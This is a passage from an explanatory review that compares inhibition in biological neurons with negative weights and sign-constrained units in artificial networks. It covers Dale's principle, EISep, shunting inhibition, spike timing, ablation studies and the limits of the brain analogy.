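where θ is a threshold. With θ = 0, inputs of 5 and 2 give an "on" value of 3 and an "off" value of 0, and reversing the inputs reverses the result. All connections between circuits are excitatory, and inhibitory units inside each circuit carry out the subtraction. The arrangement resembles unit doubling, but doubling gives two units with the same activation, while at most one of these two channels is active at a time.

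The error signals also travel in pairs. One signal, *e*⁺, increases a weight and the other, *e*⁻, decreases it. For a weight from a unit with activation *x*, the change is

Δ*w* = η*x*(*e*⁺ − *e*⁻)

where η sets the size of the step. The paper proves that this rule gives exactly the same updates as backpropagation if the weights that carry errors backwards match those that carry activity forwards. The main step is that passing both signals back through the same weights and then subtracting gives the same result as subtracting first.

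The table compares the accuracy of this network with that of ordinary networks on two sets of images, CIFAR-10 and the harder Tiny ImageNet.

| Network | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, same number of units as circuits | 54.1% | 35.6% |
| Ordinary, twice as many units | 55.5% | 37.1% |
| On and off channels | 56.5% | 42.3% |

On CIFAR-10, the same design trained by ordinary backpropagation reached 56.4 per cent, so the advantage there comes from the architecture rather than the learning rule. When the forward and backward weights started far out of alignment, accuracy fell to 41.7 per cent.

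The double-width networks match the number of output channels but not the inhibitory units inside the circuits. The experiments also did not include a version with paired channels and unrestricted signs, which would show whether the constraint itself helps. The gain may come from sending both the positive and the negative part of each difference to the next layer, since an ordinary ReLU unit would discard the negative part.

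### Letting units choose their sign

The recurrent network EISep, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2026, learns which units are excitatory and which are inhibitory. Each unit has a trainable score for each sign. During training, the two scores and random noise produce a number close to +1 or −1, which multiplies all of the unit's outgoing weights. The unit can therefore change sign, but its outgoing weights always share one sign. An extra loss term pushes the unit to settle on one sign, and after training it keeps the sign with the higher score.

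Wang and colleagues trained networks of 64 units to perform 20 tasks involving memory, decisions and changing rules. The results were as follows:

| Network | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| EISep | 96.99% |
| Ordinary network | 96.54% |
| Ordinary network with starting weights like EISep's | 97.05% |
| Earlier one-signed designs | 61–83% |

EISep therefore only matched the ordinary network here. The earlier designs with separate inhibitory units had performed as well as ordinary networks in Li and colleagues' experiments, so their success seems to depend on the tasks and training settings.

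EISep had a clearer advantage when training was less stable. When trained on four tasks in sequence, it forgot the earlier ones less than the ordinary network did. The gradients for tasks with opposite rules, such as choosing the stronger or the weaker signal, were nearly perpendicular in EISep, so learning one rule interfered less with the other. EISep also earned higher rewards in reinforcement learning, where it controlled a simulated lander and a running robot. Its advantage was much weaker on vision and algorithmic tasks.

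Wang and colleagues changed the design in several ways to test what the signs contributed. Fixing the signs at the start made performance worse, especially in reinforcement learning. Choosing a sign for each weight separately also made performance worse on every kind of task, even though this design could represent more networks. This suggests that sharing one sign across a unit helps, though separate signs also add many more random choices to training.

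In another test, they took the signs from a trained network, kept them fixed, and retrained everything else from scratch. This worked about as well as the full method on the 20 tasks but much worse in reinforcement learning. So in reinforcement learning, where EISep helps most, part of the benefit comes from being able to change signs during training.

### Two groups that compete

Wang and colleagues also trained EISep on a single task, deciding which of two noisy signals was stronger. The units formed two groups, one for each choice. Connections were mainly excitatory within a group and mainly inhibitory between groups. Since every unit has one sign, each group needs excitatory units that connect mostly to their own group and inhibitory units that connect mostly to the other.

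This arrangement can turn a small difference into a decision. Let *g*₁ and *g*₂ be the activity of the two groups, and suppose that

*g*₁(*t* + 1) = ReLU(*g*₁(*t*) − 0.5*g*₂(*t*))

*g*₂(*t* + 1) = ReLU(*g*₂(*t*) − 0.5*g*₁(*t*))

| Step | *g*₁ | *g*₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.375 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0 |

When the first group has a lead of 10 per cent, inhibition between the groups silences the second within three steps. Self-excitation then keeps the first group active without further input, which preserves the decision.

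Wang and colleagues found no such clear groups in their ordinary network and attribute the structure to the sign constraint. However, Song and colleagues had found the same pattern in an unconstrained network trained on a similar task, where units excited others that preferred the same choice and inhibited those that preferred a different one. The constraint may make this structure more likely, but it isn't necessary for it. The two studies also used different activation functions, and Song and colleagues showed only the 25 most selective of 100 units, which would make the groups look clearer.

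In Song and colleagues' constrained network, the excitatory units started out connected to all the others. After training, the two groups of excitatory units excited each other less and interacted mainly through inhibitory units. An unconstrained network does not need separate inhibitory units for this, because a unit in one group can inhibit the other group directly.

### Which differences between cell types emerge?

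In the sensory cortex, excitatory neurons are more numerous than inhibitory neurons and usually more selective, meaning that they respond strongly to fewer stimuli. They also connect more sparsely to one another and send the signals that leave an area. In *Understanding the functional and structural differences across excitatory and inhibitory neurons*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2019) tested which of these differences training alone would produce.

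The researchers trained a recurrent image classifier on CIFAR-10. Its principal units were excitatory and passed information to the next layer. Its inhibitory units acted only within their own layer, where they controlled the principal units' inputs and outputs. There were four principal units for every unit of each inhibitory type. The researchers built in both this ratio and the restriction on which units send signals to the next layer, so neither is a result of training.

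After training, the excitatory units were more selective than the inhibitory ones and had sparser connections, as in the brain. To find the cause, Sun and colleagues trained one version of the network with inhibitory principal units and excitatory local units, and another with no sign constraint.

| Principal units | More selective than local units? | Sparser connections? |
|---|---|---|
| Excitatory | Yes | Yes |
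| Inhibitory | Yes | No |
| Mixed signs | Yes | No |

The principal units were more selective in all three versions, so selectivity depended on their position in the network, not their sign. This makes sense if the next layer needs detailed information about the image. Sparse connections appeared only when the principal units were excitatory.

Changing the ratio of inhibitory to excitatory units from 1:64 to 4:1 had little effect on the difference in selectivity, but the inhibitory connections became sparser as the number of inhibitory units grew. These results come from a single architecture, in which the inhibitory units act as gates, so other kinds of inhibition might produce different patterns.

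### What this means for ordinary networks

Unit doubling shows that an ordinary ReLU unit with both positive and negative outgoing weights is equivalent to an excitatory unit and an inhibitory unit that always have the same activation. Wang and colleagues similarly suggest treating a unit in an unconstrained network as a population of neurons instead of a single cell. Such a unit has both excitatory and inhibitory effects, but the network has no separate component for each.

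Because a one-signed network and an ordinary one can compute the same function with different components, good performance under the constraint is not evidence that ordinary networks sort their units by sign. Ordinary training does make some units more consistent in sign in some image classifiers, but it must do so for some reason other than that the task requires it.

In Sun and colleagues' unconstrained version, the principal units were more selective than the local units, as excitatory neurons are in the brain, but they had outgoing weights of both signs. A unit's behaviour is therefore not a reliable way to infer its sign. Selective units in an ordinary network may simply be the ones that pass information onwards.

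Copying neurons would not be enough to extend these results to language models. The virtual weight from an MLP neuron to a later neuron can be negative even if the first neuron's output vector has no negative entries. For the neuron to have one sign in the sense of Dale's principle, its virtual weights to all later components would need to have the same sign, and its activation could never be negative. GELU and gated neurons can have negative activations. The networks in these experiments were also far smaller than modern language models, and Wang and colleagues leave open whether EISep's advantages would persist at that scale.

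## Where does the comparison with biological neurons fail?

Forcing all of a unit's outgoing weights to have the same sign copies only one property of biological neurons. Biological inhibition differs from a negative weight in several other ways, each of which rules out a conclusion we might otherwise draw about artificial units.

### Where the sign comes from

Most cortical neurons that release glutamate excite nearly all their targets, so such a neuron's effect on one target usually predicts its effect on the others. This prediction is unreliable for an ordinary artificial unit, because training sets the sign of each connection separately.

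The inference sometimes fails in animals too. *On and off signaling pathways in the retina and the visual system* explains that the eye's light-sensitive cells release glutamate in the dark. This glutamate excites one group of cells in the next layer, the OFF bipolar cells, and inhibits another, the ON bipolar cells, because the two groups have different receptors. Light lowers glutamate release, which reduces the inhibition of the ON cells.

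In the worm *C. elegans*, the neuron AIY uses acetylcholine to excite one type of cell and inhibit another. *Synaptic polarity and sign-balance prediction using gene expression data* (Fenyves, Szilágyi and colleagues, 2020) predicted the signs of the worm's synapses from the sender's transmitter and the receiver's receptor genes. It labelled 9,070 synapses excitatory, 2,580 inhibitory and 3,413 possibly both. These predictions were wrong for one of 12 connections already tested in experiments, while predictions from the transmitter alone were wrong for six. The genes show only which receptors a cell could make, so many of the synapses labelled as possibly both may have only one sign.

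Kuramochi and Doi (2019), in *An Excitatory/Inhibitory Switch From Asymmetric Sensory Neurons Defines Postsynaptic Tuning*, found the reverse arrangement in the same worm. Both neurons in a pair release glutamate onto the same type of cell, but one inhibits it and the other excites it, through different receptors.

In the mouse neurons that release both glutamate and GABA, repeated firing can shift the balance from excitation towards inhibition. *Distinct release properties of glutamate/GABA co-transmission serve as a frequency-dependent filtering* describes 1,700 trials with very weak stimulation, which produced 86 purely excitatory responses, 67 purely inhibitory ones and only 19 that were both. The small number of combined responses suggests that the two transmitters are in separate packets. When two stronger stimuli were given a tenth of a second apart, the second excitatory response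 was 46 per cent of the first, while the second inhibitory response was 60 per cent of the first.

GABA's effect may also depend on a neuron's age. It can raise the voltage of immature neurons, which contain more chloride than mature ones, though *Crosstalk Between Astrocytes and Inhibitory Neurons During Maturation* reports a debate about whether and when GABA becomes inhibitory in living animals.

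Neurons that co-release transmitters have mixed effects, as ordinary artificial units do, but for a different reason. Training can move a weight from +0.1 to −0.1 in a few small steps, while a synapse would need different receptors or transmitters to change its sign. A unit with mixed weights is therefore not evidence of anything like co-release.

### Counting cells and counting weights

Inhibitory cells make up about a third of the neurons in most of the human cortex, and about a sixth in the human primary visual cortex and the mouse cortex, according to Marín (2025), in *Development of GABAergic Interneurons in the Human Cerebral Cortex*. *Conservation and divergence of cortical cell organization in human and mouse* reports that 26 per cent of all cells in two areas of the human temporal lobe were excitatory neurons and 11 per cent were inhibitory neurons, so about 30 per cent of the neurons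 there were inhibitory.

About half of the weights in a typical artificial network are negative, while 20 to 30 per cent of biological neurons are inhibitory. These figures are not comparable, because the first counts connections and the second counts cells. They therefore don't show that artificial networks contain too much inhibition, or that 20 to 30 per cent of their units should be inhibitory.

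*Functional Implications of Dale's Law in Balanced Neuronal Network Dynamics* (Barranca, Bhuiyan and colleagues, 2022) describes a model with 4,000 excitatory and 1,000 inhibitory neurons. Each neuron receives connections from 5 per cent of the excitatory neurons and 20 per cent of the inhibitory ones, which is about 200 of each. The inhibitory connections are also about twice as strong. The inhibitory neurons are therefore only a fifth of the cells, but they provide half of the connections and nearly two-thirds of the total weight.

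### Inhibition that divides

A negative weight subtracts. A biological synapse opens channels in the cell's membrane, and this can have a different effect. The current through a set of channels is their conductance *g*, which measures how easily current flows, multiplied by the difference between the cell's voltage *V* and the channels' reversal potential *E*, the voltage at which the current stops. If we measure all voltages from rest, the voltage is steady when the leak, excitatory and inhibitory currents cancel:

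*g*_L*V* + *g*_E(*V* − *E*_E) + *g*_I(*V* − *E*_I) = 0

*V* = (*g*_E*E*_E + *g*_I*E*_I) / (*g*_L + *g*_E + *g*_I)

The inhibitory conductance appears in both the numerator and the denominator. If the inhibitory reversal potential equals the resting voltage, *E*_I is zero and inhibition affects only the denominator. *A Conductance-Based Silicon Synapse Circuit* uses the term "shunting synapse" for a synapse whose reversal potential is close to rest. Such a synapse pulls the voltage towards rest but not below it.

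Suppose that *E*_E is 70 millivolts and the leak and excitatory conductances are both 1. Without inhibition, *V* is 70/2 = 35 millivolts. With an inhibitory conductance of 2, it is 70/4 = 17.5 millivolts, so inhibition halves the response. The table gives the results for other amounts of excitation.

| Excitatory conductance | Voltage without inhibition | Voltage with inhibition | Fall | Share remaining |
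|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 mV | 0 mV | 0 mV | – |
| 0.2 | 11.7 mV | 4.4 mV | 7.3 mV | 38% |
| 1 | 35 mV | 17.5 mV | 17.5 mV | 50% |
| 3 | 52.5 mV | 35 mV | 17.5 mV | 67% |

A negative weight lowers the sum by the same amount however strong the excitation is. A shunting synapse has no effect on a cell at rest, and its effect on an excited cell depends on the strength of the excitation. This effect is closest to pure division when excitation is weak.

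Simple addition takes some effort to build from such synapses. *A Functional Subnetwork Approach to Designing Synthetic Nervous Systems*, which designs circuits of model neurons for walking robots, keeps the conductances small so that they hardly change the denominator. To make up for the weaker signal, the design uses an excitatory reversal potential 194 millivolts above rest.

Dividing the voltage does not necessarily divide the firing rate. Holt and Koch (1997), in *Shunting Inhibition Does Not Have a Divisive Effect on Firing Rates*, pointed out that a firing neuron's average voltage stays well above rest and barely depends on how fast it fires. The current lost through the shunting channels is therefore nearly constant, so it subtracts from the firing rate. Prescott and De Koninck (2003), in *Gain control of firing rate by shunting inhibition*, agreed that shunting alone does not divide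 the rate, and studied how background noise and saturation in the cell's branches change the result.

*Somatostatin-Expressing Inhibitory Interneurons in Cortical Circuits* describes experiments in the visual cortex in which moderate changes to the activity of one class of inhibitory cells scaled other neurons' responses up or down. Stronger activation of the same class seemed to subtract from the responses instead.

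Shunting can also produce something like multiplication. Groschner, Malis and colleagues (2022), in *A biophysical account of multiplication by a single neuron*, recorded from motion-detecting neurons in fruit flies. These neurons respond most when excitation arrives just as shunting inhibition is released. Suppose the inhibitory conductance in the formula above is normally 8. Excitation alone gives 70/10 = 7 millivolts, releasing the inhibition alone gives 0, and both together give 35. The test for joint dependence gives 35 − 7 − 0 + 0 = 28, whereas a cell that only added its inputs would give 0.

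Artificial networks also multiply and divide, but they do it outside the weighted sum. Gated neurons multiply two sums, normalization divides the residual stream by its size, and softmax divides each term by the total. When the attention score of one position rises, softmax lowers the attention weights of all the others, even if no negative weight connects them. Counting negative weights is therefore a poor way to measure how much inhibition a network contains.

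The entropy neurons in GPT-2 act through normalization instead of through negative weights to particular words. Some networks in which each unit's outgoing weights all have the same sign include inhibitory units that divide the activity of other units, but in most artificial networks a fixed operation shared by the whole layer does the dividing.

*Hierarchical Neural Circuit Theory of Normalization and Inter-areal Communication* describes normalization in the brain as scaling each neuron's response by the collective activity of its neighbours. This is a result that different mechanisms could produce, so finding normalization in both a brain and a language model is not evidence that they contain similar inhibitory parts.

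### Timing and location

Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, notes that we can think of an artificial unit's activation as a firing rate, since it is usually a continuous, non-negative number. A biological neuron, however, sends separate pulses, and their effect depends on when they arrive. A feedforward network, in which signals pass through the layers once, has no timing of its own, and most artificial networks have no internal noise.

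Suppose two groups of inputs each raise a neuron's voltage by 10 millivolts, the effect fades with a time constant of 10 milliseconds, and the neuron fires at 15 millivolts above rest. If the groups arrive 5 milliseconds apart, the voltage reaches 10 + 10*e*^(−0.5) = 16.1 millivolts above rest and the neuron fires. If they arrive 10 milliseconds apart, the voltage peaks at 13.7 millivolts and the neuron doesn't fire. In the first case, an inhibitory signal could prevent firing if it came just before the second group, but not if it came a few milliseconds after.

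A ReLU unit that needs two inputs together resembles a coincidence detector, but it only requires both features to be present in the same image or text, not to arrive at the same time. Timing can make two neurons with the same connections have different effects, whereas feedforward units with the same weights and biases always have the same effect.

The effect of an inhibitory input also depends on where it reaches the neuron. A neuron receives most of its inputs on branches called dendrites, and different inhibitory cells connect to different parts of it. Marín divides the inhibitory cells of the cortex into five broad classes. According to *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*, these cells include basket cells, which mostly contact the cell body and the nearest dendrites, and chandelier cells, which contact the start of the axon, where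 the neuron's pulses begin. An inhibitory synapse on one dendrite can weaken the inputs on that branch more than those elsewhere.

An artificial unit adds all its inputs together, so a negative weight has no location on the unit. Calling a group of mostly negative units "interneurons" would therefore imply a specialization they lack. It would also suggest that they act locally, as most inhibitory cells in the cortex do, but a suppression neuron in a language model writes to the residual stream, which every later layer reads.

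### Keeping activity stable

Cortical neurons excite one another in loops, so their activity could grow without limit. If a group of neurons multiplies its activity by 1.5 at each step, the activity is about 58 times as large after ten steps. If inhibition also subtracts 0.7 times the activity at each step, the factor becomes 0.8, and after ten steps the activity falls to about a tenth of its starting level.

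Barranca and colleagues studied networks in which excitation and inhibition are both much larger than the firing threshold but nearly cancel. Small fluctuations then make neurons fire at irregular times, as they do in the living brain. In one version, every neuron could send both excitatory and inhibitory signals. If each neuron receives about *K* connections of each sign, its average input is

√*K* ((*J*_E − *J*_I)*m* + *I*)

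where *J*_E and *J*_I set the strengths of excitation and inhibition, *m* is the share of neurons that are active, and *I* sets the strength of the input from outside. For a large *K*, the expression in brackets has to be close to zero, or nearly every neuron would be always active or always silent. This gives

*m* = *I* / (*J*_I − *J*_E)

With *I* = 0.2, *J*_E = 1 and *J*_I = 2, a fifth of the neurons are active at any time. If *J*_I is smaller than *J*_E, there is no balanced solution. Stability in this model therefore requires strong inhibition but not separate inhibitory cells. Barranca and colleagues found that the mixed network was better balanced when the network was small, while the version that obeyed Dale's principle responded faster to changing inputs. They suggest that Dale's principle may be so common in the brain because the brain needs to respond quickly.

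A feedforward pass has no loop, so it does not need inhibition to keep its activity stable. Activity can still grow from layer to layer, but normalization and suitable initial weights usually control it. We therefore cannot assume that inhibitory units in an image classifier stabilize it as inhibitory cells stabilize the cortex. The assumption is more reasonable for recurrent networks, and perhaps for language models that pass the residual stream through the same layers several times.

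### Lesions, silencing and ablation

Ablation takes its name and its logic from experiments in which researchers damage part of a brain and see which abilities are impaired. Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019) made this comparison explicit in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*. They removed single units from a small network that recognized handwritten digits with 94.6 per cent accuracy. The most damaging removal lowered accuracy by 44.5 percentage points. Another lowered it by 25.4 points overall but raised it by 5.7 points for the digit 5.

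They also removed groups of filters from a larger image classifier, VGG-19, and then retrained the network. It regained most of the lost accuracy within one round of training, even when up to 80 per cent of the filters in a layer were missing. Retraining was necessary because the weights of a trained network normally stay fixed while it is in use.

A brain keeps learning after an injury. If an animal performs well some weeks after a lesion, the damaged area may never have mattered for the task, or other areas may have learned to take over its role. The second explanation is impossible in an artificial network with fixed weights. Ablating part of such a network may have little effect because of redundancy or self-repair, but self-repair happens within the same run and leaves no lasting change. It is more like a brain circuit's immediate response to injury than like recovery, so a language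 model's tolerance of ablation is not evidence that it can relearn.

Temporarily silencing neurons, for example with light, is closer to ablation because the brain has less time to adapt. It still measures only the total effect, since an experimenter cannot hold every other neuron at the activity it would have had without the silencing. In an artificial network, researchers can replay the same input exactly, record every unit and fix any activation.

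Silencing also avoids one drawback of zero ablation, since silence is a normal state for a neuron.

### How much of the detail matters?

Artificial networks may still be useful models of the brain despite these differences. Whittington and Dorrell (2026) argue in *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* that surprisingly few biological details are needed to explain which method a brain uses to solve a task, and even what single neurons respond to. They point to successful models of dopamine signals and the sense of direction that leave out dendrites, spike timing and Dale's principle.

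The details they consider most important are that firing rates cannot be negative and that activity costs energy. Suppose two neurons have to represent two unrelated quantities, *a* and *b*, each spread evenly between 0 and 1. One option is for each neuron to represent one quantity. Another is to mix them:

*n*₁ = (*a* + *b*)/√2

*n*₂ = (*a* − *b* + 1)/√2

The extra 1 keeps the second neuron's activity from becoming negative. If energy use is the mean squared activity, summed over both neurons, the separate version uses 2/3 and the mixed version 7/6, or 75 per cent more. Both contain the same information, so saving energy favours neurons that each represent one thing, even without inhibitory cells.

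Whittington and Dorrell expect dendrites, ion channels and the balance of excitation and inhibition to matter less in most known cases. They suggest that transmitters affect how the brain carries out a method but not which method it uses. They list exceptions, such as neurons that compute with the timing of their spikes, and write that their thesis is far from proven. Much of their evidence concerns memory and planning, where the task is easier to define than in vision.

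A simulated neuron can also behave more simply than we would expect from its parts. In *Network-neuron interactions underlying sensory responses of layer 5 pyramidal tract neurons*, Bast, Fruengel and colleagues (2024) built detailed computer models of large output neurons in the part of the rat cortex that responds to whiskers. They based the models on the shapes of five recorded cells and simulated thousands of synaptic inputs. They then looked for the simplest formula that would predict when a model neuron fires.

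The formula counts the synapses that have just been active and gives each one a weight:

net input = Σ (distance weight × time weight), with a minus sign for inhibitory synapses

probability of firing = *f*(net input − penalty for having just fired)

The distance weight falls to about zero for synapses 500 micrometres from the cell body. The time weight peaks about 4 milliseconds after an excitatory synapse is active and about 9 milliseconds after an inhibitory one is. For one model neuron, the formula correctly predicted whether it would fire within 25 milliseconds of a touch in 96.7 per cent of trials. The average for seven model neurons was 90.9 per cent. Knowing which type of cell each input came from, beyond whether it was excitatory or inhibitory, did not improve the predictions.

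This formula is close to an artificial unit's weighted sum, except that its weights depend on time and place. In one of the models, dendrites produced their own calcium pulses in 18 per cent of trials, but the formula worked about equally well with and without the pulses, so its simplicity does not come from the dendrites being inactive.

However, the result applies only to a narrow situation. The simulations represent anaesthetized rats whose whiskers are moved for them. The formula leaves out shunting and cannot predict bursts of firing, which are more common in awake animals. Bast and colleagues contrast the formula with an earlier attempt to model a simulated neuron under many kinds of input, which required a seven-layer artificial network.

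Some biological neurons may combine their inputs in a simple way. *Global and Multiplexed Dendritic Computations under In Vivo-like Conditions* reports that a single layer of linear summation captured the voltage of a simulated granule cell, a small neuron in the cerebellum, with 95 per cent accuracy. Predicting a cell's voltage accurately does not reveal the mechanism that produces it. Meulemeester, Bast and colleagues (2026) stress in *An in silico framework for dissecting the mechanistic origins* that different combinations of cell properties can produce the same activity, so they run many models and look for mechanisms that the models share.

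### What the analogy is still good for

A weighted sum can predict a neuron's responses even if the signs of its weights do not match the neuron's real inputs. The comparison is therefore more reliable for what a system computes than for which parts excite or inhibit. For example, eye-movement circuits and networks that judge reviews both store a running total along a line of states (a line attractor), but different parts maintain it.

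The analogy is also a good source of hypotheses. Disinhibition, competition between groups and normalization all occur in the brain, and researchers can look for them in a trained network and test them by ablation. The causal definition of excitation and inhibition works in both systems.

Methods can also move between the two fields. Researchers have used the search for preferred images on both classifier units and monkey neurons. Lindsay proposes using artificial networks to check neuroscientists' tools, by testing whether a tool's results correctly predict the outcome of a new experiment on the same network. For example, researchers could first apply a method for identifying inhibitory neurons from recorded activity to a network trained under Dale's principle, where the sign of every unit is already known.
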